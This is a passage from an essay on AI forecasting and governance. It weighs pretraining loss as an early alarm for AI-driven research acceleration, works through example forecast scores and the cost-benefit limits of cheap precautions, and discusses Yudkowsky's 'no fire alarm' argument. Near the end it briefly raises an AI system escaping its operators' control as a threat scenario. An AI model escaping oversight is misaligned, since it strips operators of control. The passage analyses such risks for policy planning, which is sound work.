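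If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is driving the research, the fall should continue or speed up. Loss would fall by about 0.16 in 2027 at the new rate, and by about 0.02 at the old rate. Forecasters could give probabilities for the result now and be scored as soon as OpenAI publishes the figures. A continued fall would be only moderate evidence for the AI explanation, since ever larger computers could also produce one. OpenAI could make the test more informative by publishing how much computing power it used for each model.

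Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, offers another comparison. The backlog that gw describes was specific to OpenAI, so a similar break at Anthropic would need another explanation. Anyone who has already seen the curve cannot use its past figures as a fresh test, but could still use its figures for 2027.

METR's notes also suggest milder events. In one note, METR classifies human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In another, it looks for signs of faster discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A tester could forecast whether AI agents will set a speedrun record in 2027 without human ideas, and whether the rate of algorithm discovery will double.

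Suppose, for illustration, that the alarm raises the forecast for the speedrun from 50 to 60 percent and for algorithms from 30 to 45 percent. If AI sets the record but the rate of new algorithms does not double, the logarithmic scores add up to −1.11 with the alarm and −1.05 without it, so the indicator would have made the forecasts slightly worse. After 20 or 30 such questions, a tester would have some idea whether the indicator helps.

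Pachocki's own expectation is harder to score. According to overfeed.news, he expects "further transformative capabilities" as loss enters a range of about 0.68 to 0.70. A model with a loss of about 0.76 had already begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Reaching the range from there would take about five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one. The range is a precise threshold, but "transformative" could describe almost any impressive result, so someone would need to list in advance which results count.

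#### When to retire it

The tester could review the indicator on 31 March 2028 and drop it if its forecasts of milder events have scored no better than the baseline. The tester should also drop it if OpenAI stops publishing the figures.

A third reason for retirement may come up sooner. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree not to cross certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's response, notes that such limits would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Loss would then fall more slowly while capabilities kept rising, so the absence of an alarm would be less reassuring than it is now. If companies adopt the limits, a tester should close the old record and start a new one.

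### The objection that no alarm will come in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, argued in the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people should not expect a clear signal before AI matches human abilities. He drew on a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thought that AI would produce warning signs that people could ignore, like the smoke, but no shared signal like a fire alarm.

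He added that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not expect it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. On this view, a tester who insists on validating an indicator first will still be collecting data when the event happens.

The International AI Safety Report describes a related problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed to a danger that develops quickly.

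The pretraining loss example supports the objection, since the alarm changed a probability by only five percentage points. But part of Yudkowsky's argument is about people's willingness to act, and a registered threshold might help with that even if nobody knows its error rates. Governments and companies that agreed beforehand on what counts as an alarm would all know when it had sounded, though they could still argue about what it meant.

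People usually reply that weak indicators can justify cheap, reversible steps. After the alarm on loss, for example, a government could ask companies to report their figures every month, pay for a second outside assessment, or rehearse halting a training run. If the alarm proves false, the government can stop these measures at little cost.

This reply is sound but incomplete. A weak indicator changes fewer decisions than it might seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that a step costs $2 million and would prevent $9 million of harm if the acceleration comes. The step is worth taking if the probability of the acceleration exceeds 2/9, or about 22 percent, so an alarm that raises the probability from 20 to 25 percent changes the decision.

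If the same step would prevent $100 million of harm, it is worth taking at any probability above 2 percent, so the government should not wait for an alarm. If it would prevent only $4 million, the probability has to exceed 50 percent, and this alarm is far too weak to justify the step. The alarm changes the decision only for steps whose break-even probability lies between 20 and 25 percent.

Some steps are also less reversible than they look. If a company pauses training for a month while a rival continues, resuming does not make up the lost time. Reporting rules tend to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. But a government may also drop a precaution after several quiet years, just before it is needed.

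Easy steps may also be too small. Monthly reports would not stop an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. They mainly shorten the time between a stronger sign and a major response, so a government has to decide beforehand what that response would be and who could order it. If research did speed up fivefold, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take about ten weeks, so reviewing an indicator once a year would be much too slow.
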